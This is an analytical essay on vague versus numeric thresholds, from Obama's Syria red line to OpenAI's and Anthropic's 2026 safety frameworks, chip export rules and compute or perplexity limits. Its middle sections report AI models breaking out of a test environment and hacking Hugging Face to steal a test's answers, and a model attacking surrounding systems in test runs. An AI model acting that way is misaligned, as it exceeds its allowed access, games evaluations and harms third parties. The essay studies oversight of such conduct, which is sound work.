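Some scholars doubt that any of these wordings would have mattered much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press concluded from crises of the 1930s and the Cold War that governments judged an enemy's threats by whether it had the power to act and enough at stake to want to, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises before the First World War and concluded that when an adversary backed down, leaders usually attributed this to circumstances rather than weak character, so they didn't expect it to do so again.

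Applied to Syria, this suggests that Assad paid less attention to what Obama meant by "a whole bunch" than to the American situation in 2012. The United States had just left Iraq, was still fighting in Afghanistan and feared that jihadists would take over if Assad fell. That reading is consistent with testimony from a retired general in Damascus, who said the regime believed that the United States and its allies "did not mind the current military operations". By February 2013 those operations had contributed to a death toll that the United Nations put at well over 70,000, nearly all from conventional weapons.

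The skeptics' view also implies that Obama lost little by not striking, but critics disagree. Panetta said the retreat sent a mixed message to the world, and the US National Intelligence Council later concluded that "unenforced red lines in Syria" had damaged American influence in the Middle East. Singh (2016) recalls in *Red Line Revisited* that Obama told the Atlantic he was "very proud" of the decision. Phil Gordon, a former Middle East adviser, thought the United States should have responded militarily.

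Later research gives more support to the idea that reputation matters. A 2015 statistical study by the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Frank Harvey and John Mitton reply to the skeptics with a study of American confrontations with weaker states, from the 1991 Gulf War to Syria. They argue that such states do use past American behavior to judge how far the United States will go.

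On that view, Assad had good reason to take the threat seriously in September 2013, even with Congress about to refuse. The United States had overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq and helped rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi in Libya. Ford recalls that intelligence reports after Ghouta described Assad's circle as nervous. A skeptic would answer that American power explains the nervousness just as well, and that Ghouta had given Obama a stronger interest in acting. Assad's concession doesn't settle the argument, because he would have been afraid under either explanation.

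The most detailed study of the case combines the two approaches. In *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran argue that the outcome depended on credibility, the target's motives and assurance. They criticize the "resolve plus bombs" formula of acting tough and threatening air strikes, which did not change Syria's decisions about using gas. In their 2025 book, which Quillen reviews, they argue that Assad's overriding aim was to stay in power, and that when rebels threatened Damascus, he feared them more than an American air strike.

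The American threat lacked the assurance Schelling described, that compliance would be safe. Obama had already said that Assad must go, so the United States would still want a new government in Damascus even if Assad refrained from using gas. Russia could offer the assurance that the United States could not, and with its backing Assad gave up most of his chemical arsenal.

This helps explain why the United States failed to deter the attacks but then succeeded in making Syria disarm, even though compellence is supposed to be harder than deterrence. Knopf, who teaches at Middlebury, calls this "a nice little academic mystery" in an article from the school.

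Quillen finds the explanation persuasive about the past but hard to use for prediction. With three factors to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find one that fits the outcome. The argument about motives can also become circular, if the only sign that Assad felt threatened enough to use sarin is that he used it. In late 2024, as rebels closed in on Damascus and the regime was about to fall, Assad did not use chemical weapons. The paper proposing the explanation suggests that the collapse was too fast and the army too weak. That may be right, but the theory would have predicted an attempt.

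### What the Syrian archives could show

The available evidence suggests that Obama's wording had a modest effect. It made the small attacks of early 2013 easier for Washington to overlook, and it probably encouraged the regime to keep them small. It is much less likely to explain why Assad wanted to use gas or why the United States did not want to fight. The best evidence for this comes from the years after 2013, when small attacks continued at a similar or higher rate under an agreement that banned chemical weapons in any quantity. Small attacks went largely unpunished both before and after the agreement.

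Records of the Syrian government's decisions could overturn that judgment. If Syrian officers discussed how many deaths Washington would tolerate and sized their attacks accordingly, the vague trigger weakened deterrence. If they discussed only rebel advances, Russian support and American fatigue after Iraq, the skeptics are closer to the truth. The records would also need to cover September 2013, to show whether Assad agreed to disarm because he feared a strike or because Russia insisted.

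It isn't certain that Assad ordered the Ghouta attack. The newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported in September 2013 that German intelligence had intercepted messages in which Syrian commanders spent more than four months asking the presidential palace for permission to use chemical weapons, and were always refused. If that is accurate, officers may have acted without permission, and a clearer warning to Assad would have been addressed to someone who hadn't made the decision. Crews may also have misjudged how much sarin they were firing, in which case nobody chose to cross the line on that scale. By June 2026 the new Syrian government had given inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents, which may include the orders for the attack, if anyone wrote them down.

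## Capability thresholds described in words: OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer with a voluntary safety framework judges its own models, and if it has described a threshold in words, it has some leeway to delay a ruling against its own interests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to judge models that were near or past a threshold, and their decisions offer some evidence about whether vague wording slows the response.

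### OpenAI's promise to halt

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 policy, OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a threshold called High and a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

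A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, "without human intervention", produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protection. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model.

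| OpenAI's words | How exact they are |
|---|---|
| "zero-day" | Fairly exact. Either the makers knew of the flaw or they didn't. |
| "without human intervention" | Fairly exact, though someone still sets the task and supplies the tools. |
| "of all severity levels" | Open. The model might need to find flaws of every grade, including the worst, or only a wide range. |
| "many" | Open. OpenAI gives no number. |
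| "hardened" | Open. Most commercial systems have some protection. |
| "novel" | Open. Most new attacks combine known techniques. |
| "halt further development" | Open. It could mean all training or only the largest runs. |
| "specified" | Fairly exact but undemanding. OpenAI could satisfy it by writing the standards down. |

Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI resume work as soon as it had written its standards, before it had built any of the safeguards. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model.

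OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes a more exact test. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, or about four weeks, at a pace it can sustain for several months. Outsiders with enough data could roughly check this, but by then AI would already have been improving at five times the 2024 speed. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier, vaguer one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent".

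OpenAI's staff run the tests. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the results and makes a recommendation based on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee may reverse that decision. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a case warrants it and suitable ones are available.

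OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 outside commentary, observed that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model that did.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

The first public argument in 2026 about the framework's wording concerned the lower threshold. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the company's preset marks on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but was treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

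The framework lists several safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before the company uses it on a large scale internally. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. But it argued that the framework didn't require one. It called the existing wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

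*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that had taken effect in January. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

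The framework's text partly supports each side. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risks, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. The 2025 commentary, written long before anyone had a stake in the answer, treated cybersecurity as the one category that triggered safeguards against misalignment and did not mention autonomy as a further condition. However, a separate entry in the framework on long-range autonomy links those safeguards to a model that also has a High or Critical ability, which is close to what OpenAI said it had meant.

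Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The threshold's wording allowed OpenAI to respond to doubt either way, and the company did both in one document. It added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but went without the safeguards against misalignment because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy.

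### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models used at least three previously unknown flaws.

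Calvin thought that the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading would put the models over the threshold, but he also pointed out how OpenAI could deny it. Nolan (2026) explained in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the exploits had to be "of all severity levels", so a model might not qualify until it had also found a graver kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report when its review was complete.

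Only the first of the two definitions includes the phrase about severity. Under the second, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack wasn't novel, that the targets weren't hardened or that the models had received more than a general goal. OpenAI could have made those arguments too, since one successful attack may not show that a model could repeat it elsewhere, and the models were taking a test in which hacking was the task.

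OpenAI did not publish a ruling on the unreleased model in the weeks that followed, and the first model it designated Critical, in September, was a different one. The public therefore doesn't know whether OpenAI thinks the July attack fell short of the threshold, or by how much. A company interpreting its own policy can leave such a question unanswered, whereas a court applying a vague law has to decide the case in front of it, and people can learn something from its decision about how the next case will go.

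### Astra

The model OpenAI did designate was called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed the designation. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also discovered two unknown flaws while taking a test based on 20 recently published ones. A few systems are not obviously "many", and OpenAI did not go through the severity levels one by one. It could have used the wording on either the number of systems or the severity levels to delay the decision, as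 its critics had feared in July, but it interpreted both cautiously.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modeled on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group at first, and acknowledged that this would also hinder some legitimate security work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

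Between July and September OpenAI stopped some work, restarted part of it and let other work continue throughout.

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the July breach | Stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet; restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly |
| For two weeks after the breach | Paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
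| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and extended monitoring to all its uses as an agent |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release |

### Did the threshold cause the pause?

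OpenAI's accounts of the slowdown differ in emphasis. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. That day, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had taken the two-week pause after the breach to secure its training systems.

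The order of events suggests that the breach mattered more. OpenAI began stopping work immediately after it, before the August 7 finding. The finding had a narrower visible effect. It led OpenAI to put Astra under its strictest security rules and require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, not only in training and tests. The threshold may also have influenced the company less visibly. Officials who know that a Critical ruling may be coming have a reason to start on the safeguards early, and OpenAI had promised in the framework to do so.

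Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one interprets the vague words in the table. OpenAI never stopped all development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as taking precautions and added, "But neither is stopping." OpenAI could reply that it had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate standards, and that by September it had gone further by putting safeguards in place.

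The timing of the ruling is more troubling than any single phrase. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical, and it cleared the safeguards for release on the same day as the declaration. A promise to halt work when a model is designated Critical will never have any effect if the company waits to designate the model until its safeguards are ready. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it timed the decision to avoid a halt, and it had restricted work on Astra 25 days before the decision, when it was still unsure. But the framework set no deadline for replacing "cannot rule out" with a yes or no.

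Vague wording was also not the main cause of delay before the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, citing the company's technical report, says that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. An exact definition of Critical would have helped only if someone had reported those signs to the people who apply it.

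By August 18 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It had planned to finish a revision before any model became Critical, but it was still using the old definition when it designated Astra.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 people

Anthropic faced a similar problem, though no incident forced the company to address it. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a threshold for AI research called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at Anthropic. That is easier to picture than "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but it is still open to interpretation. A junior researcher writes and debugs code, asks colleagues for help and occasionally has a good idea, and a model might do some of these things far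 better than a person and others worse.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic explained in the system card that Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of its automated research tests that they could no longer help rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of work on the surrounding software and tools, there was a better than even chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

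Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. After following up with the other five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months, and it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

Critics objected that Anthropic had questioned again only the five respondents whose answers indicated that the threshold had been crossed. This could only lower the number reporting a crossing or leave it unchanged. Nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, or would have become less sure after talking to the people running the survey. Critics also noted that Anthropic had drawn this sample from a wider range of staff, whereas an earlier survey had concentrated on heavy users of the model, who were more likely to know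 what it could do.

Anthropic went back to the five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. Some doubted that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help, or thought that it had made their own work only slightly faster. In the follow-up, Anthropic found that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Checking contradictory answers is sensible, but the result would have been more convincing if someone without a stake in it had questioned all 16.

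The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random from a large staff and all of them had sincerely said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would include no one from a minority of that size about 5 percent of the time. In the original answers, nearly a third of the sample disagreed.

This ruling had limited practical effect. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of any new model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, partly to avoid having to decide exactly when a model crossed the line, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. It also warned that assessments like the survey would become much more ambiguous.

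### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy. The company had previously committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to add protections while others continued without them. A limit that applied to every lab would avoid that problem, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits in November.

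Anthropic's second reason, which bears more directly on wording, was that it had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. A model could clearly be approaching a threshold while the available tests were too weak to show whether it had crossed it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It relies more on regular public risk reports and less on a fixed penalty for crossing a fixed threshold. Anthropic still expects to delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over other developers. The response therefore depends on a second judgment that the company makes itself, about who is ahead.

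Critics can fairly say that Anthropic loosened its red line just as its models were approaching it. A defender can answer that the old line had already stopped working, and that a detailed report gives outsiders more to examine and dispute than a yes or no based on 16 opinions. The value of the new approach depends largely on whether an alarming report leads to any action. In August, after disclosing that its own models had breached real systems during tests, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

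OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### Acting before anyone is sure

A company can deal with a vague threshold by responding as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability and with Astra. Anthropic had done it in May 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2013, by contrast, the White House required proof that Syria had crossed the US red line before it would respond.

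Safeguards can be worth adding even when there is only a small chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would do a company 2 units of harm through delay and expense, and that lacking necessary ones would do 40 units of harm. The company should add the safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2 in 40, or 5 percent. If the harm would be 400 units, it should add them whenever the chance is above half a percent. The company's own figures may differ, because the delay falls on it while most of the harm falls on the public.

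But "cannot rule out" is also vague. Nobody can rule out anything completely, and a developer that doesn't want to act can decide the remaining doubt is too small to count. Anthropic tried to rule out a crossing with its survey, and five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers that would have made that difficult.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, adds a warning level below the threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, describes "Critical Capability Levels" in words. The laboratory then sets alert levels on its tests, low enough that a model should trigger one before reaching the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

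The gap between the alert level and the threshold depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose that a score of 80 would be dangerous, scores rise 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert level should then be 65. If a new training method doubles the pace, a model that scores 64 on one test could reach 94 by the next. A company would find it harder to argue about an alert level than about the threshold above it, because the alert level is an exact number. It would also have less reason to argue, because an alert leads only to more testing and preparation.

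The scores must still measure the danger. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's research tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to tell a useful assistant from a replacement for a researcher. Someone must also be required to act on the alert, and OpenAI's procedures failed on this point in June.

### Outside judges and limits on risk

Another proposal is to let someone outside the company make the ruling. Outsiders already do some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK institute found a general way past the model's safeguards against misuse in only about 10 hours of manual work. But OpenAI decided for itself what the tests implied and which protections its framework required.

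An independent judge would have to interpret the same wording, and no expert can determine how many systems count as "many" by studying a model more closely. But the judge would have no product to release and could be required to publish each decision with reasons. A ruling on the models in the Hugging Face breach, for example, would have established whether "of all severity levels" meant every level or a range of them, and both OpenAI and its critics could have relied on that ruling for Astra. As long as access is voluntary, though, a developer may refuse further access to a judge who rules against it.

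A more ambitious idea is to set the limit on risk and use capability to estimate it. Regulators of other dangerous technologies often do this. Aviation authorities, for instance, generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered the same approach for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They argue that a limit on risk directly defines how much danger is too much, and that capability is only a proxy for risk.

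To illustrate such a limit with invented numbers, suppose that 10 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk of an attack is about 1 percent. If the government decides that AI must not raise that risk above 2 percent, a developer can work out that its model may at most double a group's chance of success. This capability threshold is more exact than "meaningful counterfactual assistance", the phrase in OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, and the limit on risk explains why the line is where it is.

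But nobody knows how many groups are trying. If there were 3, a model that doubled their chances would produce a yearly risk of only 0.6 percent, and if there were 30, about 6 percent. The same model could be well within the limit or at three times the limit. The limit is exact, but no one can check compliance with much confidence, and a developer that makes its own estimates can choose convenient assumptions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and for now base their decisions on those thresholds. They would give risk limits a more direct role if the estimates improved, and they see governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

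### Laws that enforce a company's own words

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. After the Midas Project made its allegations in February, the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

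This kind of law could reward vague drafting. A company that promises to halt when a model passes a particular test can be caught breaking that promise. If it instead promises to halt when a model has "many" dangerous abilities, it can dispute what "many" means, and if it promises only the minimum, it has no further promise to break. Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low because a company need only choose a plan, describe it honestly and avoid violating it, and may change the plan when it likes. OpenAI responded to the February complaint by saying that its wording had been ambiguous and that it would make the narrower meaning explicit in a later version.

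Companies can also choose which of their promises to put in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which includes its promise to halt, for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases. That may simply be careful compliance, but the more capable model in the July breach was internal, and The Next Web reported that European rules on reporting incidents may not cover it either.

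The incentive to be vague has limits. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company cannot quietly weaken a promise. Customers, employees and other governments also read these policies, and they may trust a company less if its thresholds are meaningless. Calvin and Johnston could cite OpenAI's framework against it in July only because the framework was published.

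Legislators could go further by specifying what a framework must contain, such as a test for each threshold, a deadline for deciding doubtful cases and the name of whoever decides them. Courts could also borrow a rule from contract law, where they often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to follow the broader reading of its safeguards in February or clarify the text before releasing the model. A company could still avoid this by promising less, so the rule would work best if the law also set a minimum for every framework.

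## Limits set by a number: chip rules, training compute and perplexity

OpenAI and its critics could argue over how many hacked systems count as "many" because nobody had written down a number. Writing one down would have settled that argument, but OpenAI would then have known exactly how far it could go. How much that matters depends on what someone can achieve without crossing the limit. American export rules for AI chips provide two examples with very different outcomes.

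### Chips designed around a rule

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips suited to training large AI models. A chip needed a license only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. That score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, met both conditions.

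Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second but calculated as fast as the A100. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test". It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Slower links can lengthen training, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model that rivaled leading American ones, on 2,048 H800s.

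In October 2023, the department dropped the rule's condition about data exchange, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. It also extended the controls to many chips that scored above 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368.

| Chip | Data exchange (GB per second) | Performance score | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | None |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 600 GB per second (2022) |
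| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | None |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 600 GB per second (2022) |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Score of 2,400 (2023) |

The H20 came within 1.3 percent of its limit, while the A800 stayed a third below its own. Yet the A800 calculated as fast as the chip it replaced, whereas the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's performance score. When a rule limits the wrong quantity, a company can stay well below the limit and still give up little performance.

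The 2023 rule left a smaller gap because it did not limit how fast a chip could read its own memory. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100. This speed matters most when a model is producing text, which it does both for users and during reinforcement learning, where it attempts the same tasks many times.

In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not require a license for the H20, which Nvidia had built to comply with the rule, until April 2025. It imposed the requirement in a letter to Nvidia rather than by publishing a new numerical limit, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

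The administration reversed that decision within months. In January 2026 the department began considering licenses case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same performance score as the H100, fell within those limits, but Nvidia's newest chips did not. This time the government changed the limit because it had changed its mind about what China should be able to buy, rather than because anyone had found a way around it.

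### Counting the operations used in training

Legislators have applied a similar idea to AI models by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

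California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above that line and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework. Neither law bans a model for crossing its threshold.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Reaching the threshold also costs millions of dollars, so most universities and small companies stay below it. Models trained with more computation have also usually been more capable.

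Epoch AI points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. DeepSeek's V3 is an example. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at 6 operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

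Stronger evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. If one did, SB 53 would still require Anthropic to have a safety framework, because that duty falls on the company. The duty to publish a report at release applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

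When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company thinks it trains its models more efficiently. But lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the new threshold soon afterward.

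Later stages of training also weaken these thresholds. Both laws count the operations a developer spends on reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by moving work there. But a given amount of computation may add more ability in reinforcement learning than in the first stage. Neither law counts the computation a finished model uses when it spends longer on a question.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, a developer can argue that a model above it isn't one, and the Commission can update the threshold. Officials can then apply the threshold to ordinary cases and have to argue only about the exceptions.

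### What perplexity measures

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure closer to what a model can do, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity is a measure used in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every token in a test text. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss.

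Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent in three successive predictions. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and they average 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures its models on its own computer code, which it keeps out of their training. Each loss it has published converts to a geometric average of the probabilities a model gave the correct tokens, because the loss averages logarithms. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the losses below.

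| Model or range | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki's case rests on the view that a model's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness it. If so, the loss tracks progress at its source. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also counts in the loss's favor that it has outlasted many tests of particular skills.

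A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on training compute. If a developer learns to reach a loss of 0.76 with half the computation, the resulting model is further from a compute threshold but just as close to a limit on loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment that makes this point, written in a personal capacity by an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

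But nobody can yet tell from a model's loss how dangerous it is. The same article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would be as exact as Reagan's 5 percent limit on Pakistani enrichment, but neither number stands out from the numbers around it.

### "Evolving limits" without a first limit

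Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They described perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation of "model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would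 check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

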